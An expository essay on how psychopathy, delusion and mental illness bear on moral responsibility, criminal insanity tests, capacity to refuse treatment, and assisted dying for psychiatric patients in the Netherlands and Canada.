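Wolf grouped JoJo with a man who has delusions because neither can guide his conduct by how things are. This grouping is reasonable for deciding whom to blame, but it works badly as an account of illness.

JoJo learned his values as other children do, from a parent he admired. His values can be explained without any failure in his mind, and he would probably have grown up decent if a kind family had adopted him at birth. Hadfield's illness came from a head injury rather than his upbringing, so moving him to another family would not have cured him. By Wakefield's definition of disorder, JoJo is not ill, because none of his mental mechanisms has stopped working as it should. His beliefs may also be normal at his father's court, whereas a delusion sets a person apart from those around him.

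LT and JoJo also differ in how they respond to evidence. LT heard from the man himself that her belief was false. JoJo has no such fact to learn, because he already knows that his victims are in agony. People who think he has missed something usually mean that he fails to see how much their agony matters.

The normative half of Wolf's definition is useful in some clinical cases, and severe depression may be one. A depressed mother may know that her children love her and that her work has helped people, yet be unable to see value in any of it. She may reason well and make no factual mistake. If her children's love does matter, she has lost some ability to appreciate the world as it is, an ability JoJo never had.

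Wolf's definition of sanity also leaves out control. Brink and Nelkin use "normative competence" for the capacities that responsibility requires, which they divide into recognising reasons and acting on them. The woman who washes her hands until she is late for work recognises everything she needs to, so she is sane in Wolf's sense, but her control fails. "Normative competence" also suits JoJo better than "insanity", because a person can lack it without anybody calling her mentally ill.

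### The mask of sanity

JoJo might only be ignorant because of where he grew up. This is harder to say of people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, deceit and impulsive behaviour. Many of them grew up among ordinary people and heard the usual moral lessons.

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His patients were charming and intelligent, with no delusions or obvious signs of irrational thinking. They also lied, felt no remorse, and seemed incapable of love. Prichard's "moral insanity" had covered some similar people, but Cleckley described a much more definite type. He thought their apparent sanity concealed a disorder as grave as psychosis. He believed they could talk convincingly about shame or affection without knowing from experience what the words meant.

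The psychopaths Cleckley described were bad at looking after their own interests. They threw away jobs and marriages for trivial thefts and pointless lies, and kept doing so after every punishment. Cleckley's list of symptoms included poor judgement, failure to learn from experience and failure to follow any plan of life, although psychopaths are often cited as perfectly rational people without a conscience. Their behaviour violates the norm of taking the necessary means to one's ends only if they still intended to keep what they threw away.

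Researchers now usually identify psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist, devised by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater uses an interview and official records to score a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits. North American researchers commonly count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. Because several of the scores depend on past misconduct, and most studies are done in prisons, the findings may not apply to callous people who stay out of trouble.

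### Learning from punishment and playing for money

Later research has not supported Cleckley's impression that his patients were unusually clever. A meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found that people with more psychopathic traits scored very slightly lower on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about −0.07. Their general reasoning ability is roughly normal.

In 1957, the American psychologist David Lykken tested how well psychopathic people learn to avoid punishment. His participants worked through a maze with 20 choice points, each with four levers. The correct lever moved them on, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the correct levers about as well as others did, but were worse at avoiding the ones that shocked them. Frank Schmauk found in 1970 that this difference disappeared when a wrong choice cost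 money. His psychopathic participants could learn from a penalty that mattered to them, so Lykken's result may reflect fearlessness rather than an inability to learn.

In 1987, Joseph Newman and colleagues used a card game to find a subtler problem in psychopathic prisoners. Each card won or lost the same small sum. One card in ten lost at first, then two in ten, and so on until every card lost. A player who understood this would stop around the fortieth or fiftieth card. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than other prisoners and lost more. But when the game showed them a running record of their results and made them wait five seconds before the next card, they did as well as the others. They evidently could use the information once something interrupted them.

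Newman proposed that psychopathic people who are pursuing a reward fail to shift attention to anything else. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled the tests of this idea and found a correlation of about 0.2 between psychopathy and the predicted failures. The effect is real but too small to explain Cleckley's patients by itself.

Experiments with money also give mixed results. Andreas Mokros and colleagues (2008) had 24 psychopathic patients from secure hospitals and 24 healthy people play a game in which each player chose to cooperate or compete. The patients competed more and earned more. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer. Osumi and Ohira (2010) found that Japanese students with more psychopathic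 traits accepted more unfair offers. But when Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010) tested American prisoners, the psychopathic ones with low anxiety rejected more unfair offers than other prisoners, giving up money to punish the proposer. They also gave less when they alone decided how much to give. Their behavior was much like that of patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe.

Neither pattern proves irrationality, since a person may consistently prefer revenge to a few dollars. Still, the prisoners do not fit the popular image of a cold calculator.

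### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic patients distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people, including young children, say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients. The psychopathic group did not draw the distinction, and tended to say that both kinds of act were wrong even if the authorities allowed them.

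Patients hoping for release have a reason to call every act wrong. To remove that incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners that people regard exactly half of the acts on a list as wrong even where no rule forbids them, and asked them to identify those acts. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist did not predict how well prisoners did, although those who scored high on emotional deficits did somewhat worse.

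Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) had 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people judge dilemmas about harming one person to save several. The three groups answered in much the same pattern, and the paper's title gives its conclusion, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. Fourteen psychopathic offenders are too few to rule out moderate differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) pooled the research and found a weak link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, with correlations below 0.2.

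Moral knowledge, in the sense of knowing which acts others condemn, therefore seems largely intact. Wolf's definition also requires appreciation, and a man who can pick out the wrong acts on a list might still not see why they matter. But if he can answer every question correctly, the only evidence that he lacks appreciation is his behavior, which the lack of appreciation is meant to explain.

### A failure of reason or of feeling

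Philosophers have used psychopathy to test moral rationalism, the theory that moral requirements come from reason. Shaun Nichols argued in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) that psychopaths reason about as well as other people but have a defective grasp of morality. Because they lack a normal emotional response to others' suffering, he concluded that the capacity for moral judgement must depend on that response and not on reason alone. His main evidence was Blair's results, which Aharoni's study weakens.

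Heidi Maibom replied in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that psychopaths reason poorly about what to do. They fixate on one goal, fail to adjust when pursuing it stops bringing rewards, and neglect what their own plans require. These are faults in practical reason, the kind of reason Kantian rationalists had in mind. A person who can hardly govern himself by his own long-term aims can't be expected to govern himself by principles everyone could share.

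Jeanette Kennett agreed that Nichols's idea of reason was too narrow. She also compared psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to read others' feelings but are highly conscientious, and she took this to show that concern for reasons matters more to morality than empathy does. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can have difficulty reading a feeling and still care about it. Many autistic people are distressed once they realise that someone is hurt, so their conscientiousness may depend on feeling as much as anyone else's does.

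Maibom is right that the evidence does not show psychopaths to be flawless reasoners. But the faults she relies on are modest and improve when a game slows the player down. Many people with ADHD are impulsive and bad at sticking to plans without being callous, so poor self-government cannot by itself explain cruelty, which Nichols explains better.

His side faces a similar difficulty, because the emotional deficits are also less consistent than the stereotype suggests. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016) reviewed research on fear and found that people with psychopathy were worse at detecting and responding to threats, but found little evidence that they do not feel afraid. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed research using Hare's checklist and concluded that this research does not support the view that people who score high have no conscience.

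Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or rejecting another. Areas that are active when people feel such things themselves responded less in the offenders than in healthy men. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Brain activity is an indirect sign of feeling, and an offender may follow the instruction without caring about the person on the screen. But if he can feel with others when he tries, and seldom tries, he has at least part of the ability that Wolf calls sanity. On her account, that would make him more like Rose than JoJo.

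## What the distinction changes in criminal and medical law

An offender who could empathise with his victims if he tried, but seldom tries, has no excuse in criminal law. Brink (2013) argues in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* that courts should excuse people who lack the ability to recognise and act on reasons, because they had no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. If courts also excused people who had the ability and failed to use it, they would have to excuse every crime, since every crime by a capable person involves that failure. Judges therefore have to decide which abilities matter and how much of each a person needs, as do doctors when a patient refuses treatment.

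### The M'Naghten rules

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, a Scottish woodturner who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, fatally shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the prime minister, Robert Peel. M'Naghten apparently took Drummond for Peel. The jury acquitted him as insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords put questions to the senior judges, whose answers became the M'Naghten rules. Under these rules a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind gave him such a "defect of reason" that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

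Both parts of the test concern knowledge, not skill in choosing means. In Erskine's example, a man who kills a person he mistakes for a potter's vessel does not know what he is doing, however carefully he planned to smash the pot. Wrongness is harder to judge, because a deluded killer may know that his act is illegal and still think it right. In 1952 an English appeal court upheld the murder conviction of a man named Windle, who had given his suicidal wife a fatal dose of aspirin and then said he supposed he would hang for it. The judges took "wrong" to mean illegal, and by that standard Hadfield, who knew his life was forfeit, would have no defence. In 1915 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo had taken a different view, using the example of a devoted mother who kills her baby because she believes God has commanded it. She knows her act is illegal, but Cardozo thought it mockery to say she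 knows it is wrong. His reading is closer to Wolf's definition of sanity, since it requires some grasp of value as well as fact.

The judges of 1843 gave a separate answer about people who have a delusion but are otherwise sane. A court should proceed as follows.

1. Suppose that the facts were as the defendant believed them to be.
2. Decide whether the law would have allowed his act in that situation.
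3. Excuse him only if it would.

Under the M'Naghten rule on delusions, a man who kills because he believes his victim is about to kill him goes free if the law would have allowed him to kill a real attacker. A man who kills in revenge for an imagined injury to his reputation does not. A court applying this rule excuses the false belief and judges how the defendant acted on it, much as Locke did with the man who thinks he is a king. But good means-end reasoning is not enough for an acquittal. If a woman with a delusion of persecution stabs the man she thinks is following her, she may have chosen an effective way to get rid of him, but the law does not allow stabbing a person merely for following someone. M'Naghten would probably have lost under the rule, because Drummond was only walking down the street.

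The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley complained in the 1870s that the rule obliges a deluded man to be "reasonable in his unreason, sane in his insanity". A defender can answer that the law punishes real victims of persecution who take revenge, so it should not be more lenient with people who only imagine they are persecuted. But a real victim can go to the police and may learn from them that the danger has passed, while a deluded person's belief resists the information that would stop him, as LT's did when the man himself denied it.

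### Planning and intent

Planning can still be evidence against a defendant. Someone who waits until nobody is watching probably knows that other people would stop him. In 2001 Andrea Yates, a Texas woman with severe psychotic depression, drowned her five children after her husband had left for work, then called the police. Prosecutors argued that the waiting and the call showed she knew the killing was wrong. Her defence said she believed she was saving the children from hell. A jury convicted her in 2002, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because an expert witness had given false testimony. In 2006 a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity. Her timing was consistent with both verdicts, because it showed that she could plan and predict what her husband would do, but not whether she could see that the killing was wrong.

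Planning counts for much more in Kansas, which abolished the separate insanity defence in the 1990s. A defendant there can use mental illness to show that he did not intend to kill a person, but not to show that he could not tell right from wrong. James Kahler, who had severe depression, shot dead his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters in 2009. His lawyers argued that the Constitution required Kansas to let him plead that he had been unable to recognise that the killings were wrong. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) the US Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that states had never agreed on one test of insanity and could choose their own. She added that a Kansas judge can consider a defendant's illness at sentencing and can send him to a hospital instead of a prison.

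In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer compared two imaginary killers. One shoots a man because he thinks the man is a dog, and the other because he thinks a dog ordered him to. Kansas acquits the first and convicts the second, although both are equally out of touch with reality. This is a strong objection, because the Kansas rule excuses a delusion about what one is shooting at but not one about why one should shoot. Kagan's point about sentencing softens the result for the second man, but he is still convicted of murder.

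The table adds a defendant who knows he is doing wrong but whose illness leaves him largely unable to stop. It also includes the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

| Defendant | M'Naghten rules in England | Model Penal Code | Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks he is shooting a dog | Excuse | Excuse | Not guilty, for lack of intent |
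| Thinks a dog has rightly ordered the killing, but knows it is illegal | No excuse | Depends on the version a state adopts | Guilty |
| Knows it is wrong but is largely unable to stop | No excuse | Excuse | Guilty |

### Control and rational capacity

Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant is not responsible if a mental disease or defect leaves him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal or to conform to the law. States may replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness", which can decide the case of a man who obeys a dog's commands, knowing that his act is a crime but believing that it is right. The M'Naghten rules do not include the second test, whether the defendant could act on what he knew. The English Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2022 in the case of Jonathan Keal, who had attacked his parents and grandmother while psychotic. The court held that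 believing he has no choice does not give a man an insanity defence if he knows that his act is wrong.

About half the American states had adopted the Model Penal Code's insanity test or something like it by 1982, when a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to assassinate President Reagan. Congress then removed the clause about control from federal law, and several states did the same. Critics doubted that any expert could distinguish an impulse a person could not resist from one he did not resist.

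Brink defends the clause because he and Nelkin hold that responsibility requires the ability to act on reasons as well as to recognise them. His examples of people who may lack control include those with paralysing fears, those whose depression makes them too listless to do what they think best, and Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway worker who could no longer follow his own judgement after an iron bar passed through his skull. Brink distinguishes three levels of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive person always recognises and acts on a sufficient reason, a moderately responsive person does so regularly, and a weakly responsive person would do so in at least one situation. He thinks responsibility requires roughly moderate responsiveness.

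Weak responsiveness is close to Caplan's gun-to-the-head test. Brink imagines a woman whose fear of leaving home is so strong that only an imminent threat of death would make her go out. She is weakly responsive, but it would be harsh to blame her for staying inside when going out was the only way to prevent a minor property crime. The doughnut example raised the same difficulty for Caplan. Brink admits that "regularly" is vague, so his standard does not give an expert witness a clear line.

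Stephen Morse, an American professor of law and psychiatry, argues in *Uncontrollable Urges and Irrational People* (2002) that the law does not need a separate test of control. He thinks the excuse rests on a lack of rational capacity, which is a general ability to get the facts right, reason about them and respond to good reasons. Illness matters when it takes away enough of this capacity. A diagnosis does not excuse anyone by itself, and neither does the fact that an illness caused the act, since every act has causes. Morse thinks most supposed losses of control are better described as failures of rationality, because a terrible craving or fear can stop a person from thinking about anything else. If she can still think about other things, she is making a choice, though a hard one.

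On Morse's view, planning does little to show that someone is responsible, because a person can plan well and be unable to see any reason against the plan. His "rational capacity" includes the ability to see such reasons, so it covers far more than instrumental rationality. Morse has argued that people with severe psychopathy should have an excuse if they cannot grasp moral reasons, however well they pursue their goals. The law does not recognize this excuse, and the Model Penal Code expressly excludes from "mental disease or defect" abnormalities that appear only in repeated crime or antisocial conduct.

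The compulsive washer is a difficult case for him. He can say that fear distorts her thinking at the sink, but she knows the washing is pointless while she is doing it. If she cannot stop, Brink's description fits her better. Courts seldom have to choose between the two accounts, since few people commit a serious crime while fully understanding why it is wrong and trying to stop themselves.

### Refusing treatment

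Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person's capacity to decide is specific to one decision at one time, and doctors must presume that an adult has it. A person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her choice. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

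Lawyers call this a functional test because it concerns how someone decides. A status test would depend on the person's diagnosis, and an outcome test on what she chose. The functional test measures a limited kind of epistemic rationality, concerning a few facts, and the ability to apply those facts to one's own ends. It sets no standard for those ends, so a woman who understands that an operation would save her life can refuse it if she cares more about something else.

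The Act largely follows a test from *Re C* (1994). C was a 68-year-old patient with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He falsely believed that he had had a great international career in medicine. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon estimated that he had a 15% chance of surviving without a below-knee amputation. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. More limited treatment removed the immediate danger, but the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C asked the High Court to forbid the operation.

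The judge, Mathew Thorpe, considered whether C could take in and retain what the doctors told him, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He decided that C could, and forbade amputation without C's written consent. C resembles Locke's man who is mad on one subject and sensible on others, but his delusion was about medicine, so it was harder to separate from his decision. His faith in his own expertise might have made him too confident of surviving, but Thorpe found that it had not prevented C from understanding the risk. The case was easier than it might have been because many people without any illness would dread losing a leg and might make the same choice.

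The case of Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old from Norwich, was harder because she had caused the danger herself. In September 2007, after a long history of mental health problems and suicide attempts, she drank a lethal amount of antifreeze and called an ambulance. She carried a letter saying that she wanted comfort and company while she died, but no treatment to save her life. Doctors judged that she had capacity and gave her medicine to make her comfortable, and she died in hospital. The coroner supported their decision. The main parts of the 2005 Act took effect a few weeks later, so the doctors relied on earlier court decisions, including *Re C*.

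She had swallowed antifreeze several times before and had accepted treatment. A critic can take this as a sign that her wish to die was unstable, but it also meant that she knew better than most patients what the treatment involved. Some psychiatrists thought the doctors should have used the Mental Health Act 1983, which then allowed them to detain people on grounds of risk and treat their mental disorder without consent, even if they had capacity. English courts had sometimes counted treating the results of a disorder as part of treating the disorder. A patient's right to refuse could therefore depend on which statute her doctors chose.

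### How many patients have capacity

Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum published the largest early study of these abilities, the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, in 1995. They tested understanding, appreciation (seeing that the facts apply to oneself) and reasoning in people in hospital with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and in people living in the community. On each test, only about a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia did badly, but 52% did badly on at least one, compared with 24% of the patients with depression and 12% of those with heart disease.

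Later figures vary. A 2007 review by David Okai and colleagues found that in a typical study 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. Paul Lepping and colleagues (2015) pooled more studies and put the figure at 45%, compared with 34% for patients in medical settings. The figure depends partly on which patients a study includes. Gareth Owen and colleagues (2008) found that, among people admitted to psychiatric wards in London, 86% of those detained against their will lacked capacity, compared with 39% of those who had come voluntarily.

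These figures undermine any rule that treats a diagnosis as proof of incapacity, since roughly half or more of psychiatric inpatients can make their own decisions about treatment. They also show that illness often removes capacity, and they may understate how often, because the sickest patients are the least likely to agree to take part in research. In 2013 Owen and colleagues compared psychiatric and medical inpatients. They found that medical patients who lacked capacity, many of whom had some cognitive impairment, tended to have trouble with reasoning, while psychiatric patients who lacked it had more trouble with appreciation. The women with long-standing anorexia whom Elzakkers tested also had more trouble with appreciation. A test of logic would miss this problem in a patient who follows every step of her doctor's explanation but thinks it is about somebody else.

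### Whether capacity tests judge people's ends

Doctors seldom check the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. In some jurisdictions they also apply a stricter test when the consequences are more serious, so a patient may have enough capacity to accept an operation but not enough to refuse it. Both practices let the doctor's opinion of a decision affect the judgment of whether the patient is able to make it.

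Critics see a deeper problem in the requirement to "use or weigh" information. In 2012 an English judge, Peter Jackson, decided that a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia lacked capacity to refuse food. She understood that she would die, but he found that she could not weigh the advantages of eating in any meaningful way because her need to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also has such a card, and English courts allow the refusal even when the patient will die. If the difference is that one value comes from an illness and the other from a religion, the judge is relying on something like the concept of pathological values that Tan and her colleagues proposed for anorexia.

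An assessor can look for failures unrelated to the value, as with the woman who wanted to eat the melon and could not, but that does not help with a patient like E, who wholeheartedly puts thinness first.

Judges can also uphold choices they find hard to sympathise with. In 2015 Alistair MacDonald heard the case of a 50-year-old woman who had damaged her kidneys with an overdose. Doctors expected her to recover with dialysis, but she refused it because she feared growing old and poor and had lost what she called her sparkle. Two psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity. MacDonald ruled that she had it, since she understood her prospects and had weighed them by her own values, which it was not his role to assess. The case shows that the distinction between how a person decides and what she wants can hold in practice, but that the outcome depends heavily on who applies it.

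Even a purely procedural test may depend on a view of what makes a life good. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman of 54 with advanced Alzheimer's disease who lost her place in her books, painted much the same picture every week and was unusually happy. He thought that if she had earlier asked in writing not to have life-saving treatment in this condition, doctors should respect the request, because autonomy protects a person's capacity to shape her life as a whole, and Margo had lost that capacity. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that many people with dementia still value things, and that this is enough to make their present wishes deserve respect even if they can no longer plan. Someone can take either side without judging Margo's goals, but Dworkin's position assumes that a life should have a plan.

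### Equal legal capacity

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others" and to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that Article 12 rules out functional tests as well as status tests. It thought that such tests fall unfairly on disabled people and rely on the false assumption that an assessor can accurately assess how another person's mind works. The committee said that when nobody can find out what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their own view of her interests.

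Michael Bach and Gerard Quinn, two advocates of this approach, argue that most people would fail a capacity test if assessors applied it strictly. Few patients understand the probabilities behind a scan result, and many care less than they should about the distant future. Healthy people are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon gives its survival rate rather than its death rate, yet they keep the right to decide. Assessors using these tests therefore seem to penalise unusual failures of rationality and overlook common ones. Autistic people, who are less prone to some common failures, have particular reason to object.

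Defenders of functional tests can accept that the threshold is roughly what most people manage, but they have to show that falling below it is worse for people as well as less common. That is plausible for someone who refuses insulin because a voice has told her it is poison, but much less plausible for someone who misjudges a small risk. In England and Wales, a finding of incapacity also requires an impairment of the mind or brain, which makes the charge of discrimination harder to answer. Two people may be equally unable to weigh a decision, but only the one with an impairment loses the right to make it. Removing the requirement would treat them alike but expose many more people to interference.

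George Szmukler, a psychiatrist who supports a single capacity-based law for physical and mental illness, accepts the convention's language of will and preferences but thinks the two can conflict. A man in a manic episode may prefer to give away his savings today although for thirty years he has wanted to provide for his children. Respecting his will means overriding his preference. Szmukler can therefore answer the committee without appealing to what is good for the man. His approach doesn't help when the illness began so early, or has lasted so long, that nobody can say what the person wanted without it.

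### Assisted dying for mental illness

A doctor who respects a refusal like Wooltorton's only has to let the patient decide. Where the law allows doctors to help people die, they must also judge that the patient's suffering has no acceptable remedy, and if the patient is mentally ill, the wish to die may be part of the illness they would normally treat.

Dutch euthanasia law has no separate rule for mental illness. Since 2002, a doctor who ends a patient's life at her request commits no crime if he meets the legal requirements and reports the death. He must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and he and the patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative. He must also inform her about her prospects, consult an independent doctor and carry out the procedure with due care. The Dutch Supreme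 Court had already held in 1994 that the suffering need not have a physical cause. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check each case afterwards, work from a 2022 code that explains the law in more detail. In psychiatric cases, they expect the doctor to consult a psychiatrist as well. UnHerd, a British opinion site, describes a woman with a severe compulsion to clean who asked to die after a spinal fracture left her unable to clean. Her doctors did not consult a psychiatrist, and the committee found a breach because a doctor must use "great caution" when a request arises from a mental disorder.

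The Dutch health minister told parliament in *Levensbeëindiging* (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2026) that the euthanasia review committees had received 10,341 reports of euthanasia in 2025, 3.8% more than in 2024. Mental disorders accounted for 174 of the cases, 45 fewer than the year before, according to NL Times (2026). Eunews reported in 2025 that the committees had been urging doctors to take more care in psychiatric cases, especially with younger patients. That may explain the fall, but the committees publish their figures without giving causes.

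Dutch psychiatrists commonly assess capacity by the abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso defined, but the published case reports rarely cover all of them. Samuel Doernberg, John Peteet and Scott Kim (2016) read the reports on 66 psychiatric cases. Of these, 36 discussed capacity only by giving an overall verdict, and three covered all the abilities. The doctors involved disagreed about the patient's capacity in eight cases. The reports are summaries, so some assessments may have been more thorough than they appear.

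Canada does not currently allow assisted dying for people whose only condition is a mental illness. In 2015 its Supreme Court struck down the ban on helping competent adults to die when a "grievous and irremediable" condition causes them intolerable suffering. Parliament legalized assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, and in 2021 extended it to people whose death was not. Under the 2021 amendment, mental illness does not count as a qualifying illness, disease or disability, but this exclusion was due to end in March 2023. Parliament has postponed that date twice, most recently to 17 March 2027. Quebec and Alberta have passed their own prohibitions.

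Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that the government now wants to remove the exclusion's expiry date, as a parliamentary committee recommended in June. Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026) reports that the House of Commons passed the bill at second reading on 17 November by 225 votes to 89 and sent it to its justice committee. The exclusion will lapse in March unless the bill becomes law or Parliament acts in some other way. The bill would also allow some people to request an assisted death in advance, for example after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) specifies that they would have to be suffering intolerably when the request was carried out, so a woman as contented as Margo would not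 qualify.

The Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying's *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026) summarises the evidence behind the June recommendation. One of its main subjects is Canadian Psychiatric Association guidance that requires assessors to decide whether a request comes from an acute crisis, is a symptom of a psychiatric condition, or is "a reasoned wish to die". These categories can overlap. Suppose a woman has had severe depression for twenty years and no treatment has helped. She would not want to die if she were not ill, so her wish is in one sense a symptom. But she may also want to die because she expects another twenty years of the same, and cancer patients give similar reasons. Even if her illness caused the wish, she may not have reasoned badly.

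Her forecast might settle the question. If she would want to live once she learned that she was likely to recover, her wish to die depends on a belief about the future, and depressed people tend to expect too few good events. She might understand every fact her psychiatrist gives her, pass a capacity interview, and still be too sure that nothing will change. But somebody would need a better forecast to check hers, and several witnesses told the committee that psychiatrists cannot reliably tell which patients will never improve. Karin Neufeld, a psychiatrist, described a man who she thought would have met the criteria and who now wants to live.

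Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 long-ill patients ask to die, that 300 of them will never improve, and that psychiatrists classify 80% of each group correctly. They will correctly judge 240 patients irremediable and wrongly judge 140 others irremediable, so more than a third of the people they approve would have improved. Nobody knows the real figures. Mona Gupta, a psychiatrist who defended the guidance, thinks assessors have a workable way to judge a patient's treatment history, and other witnesses pointed out that some physical conditions are hard to predict too.

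The evidence that requests for assisted dying overlap with suicidal crises is indirect. Allison Crawford, the chief medical officer of Canada's suicide helpline, testified that 74% of the people who mentioned assisted dying had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other contacts. But people who contact a suicide helpline are a poor sample of those who make a formal request, and the guidance bars assessors from considering anyone in an acute crisis. Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells, who dissented from the committee's recommendation, thought much of the evidence before it was poor. In their *Dissenting Report* (2026), they asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court.

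The exclusion does not rest on a finding that mentally ill people cannot decide to die. Pierre Gagnon, a psychiatrist who thinks the exclusion is justified, told the committee that he had assessed patients with mental disorders as capable of refusing life-saving treatment. He bases the distinction on suicidal thoughts being part of mental illness in a way that they are not part of physical illness. Gupta asked why, in that case, someone who has been suicidal may have an assisted death if she also has a qualifying physical disorder. Bill C-41 answers only part of this question, by preventing a patient with both kinds of illness from relying on the mental one to meet any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition. She could still qualify if her physical illness met the definition alone, even if she had the same depression and history of suicidal thoughts as a patient who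 is excluded.
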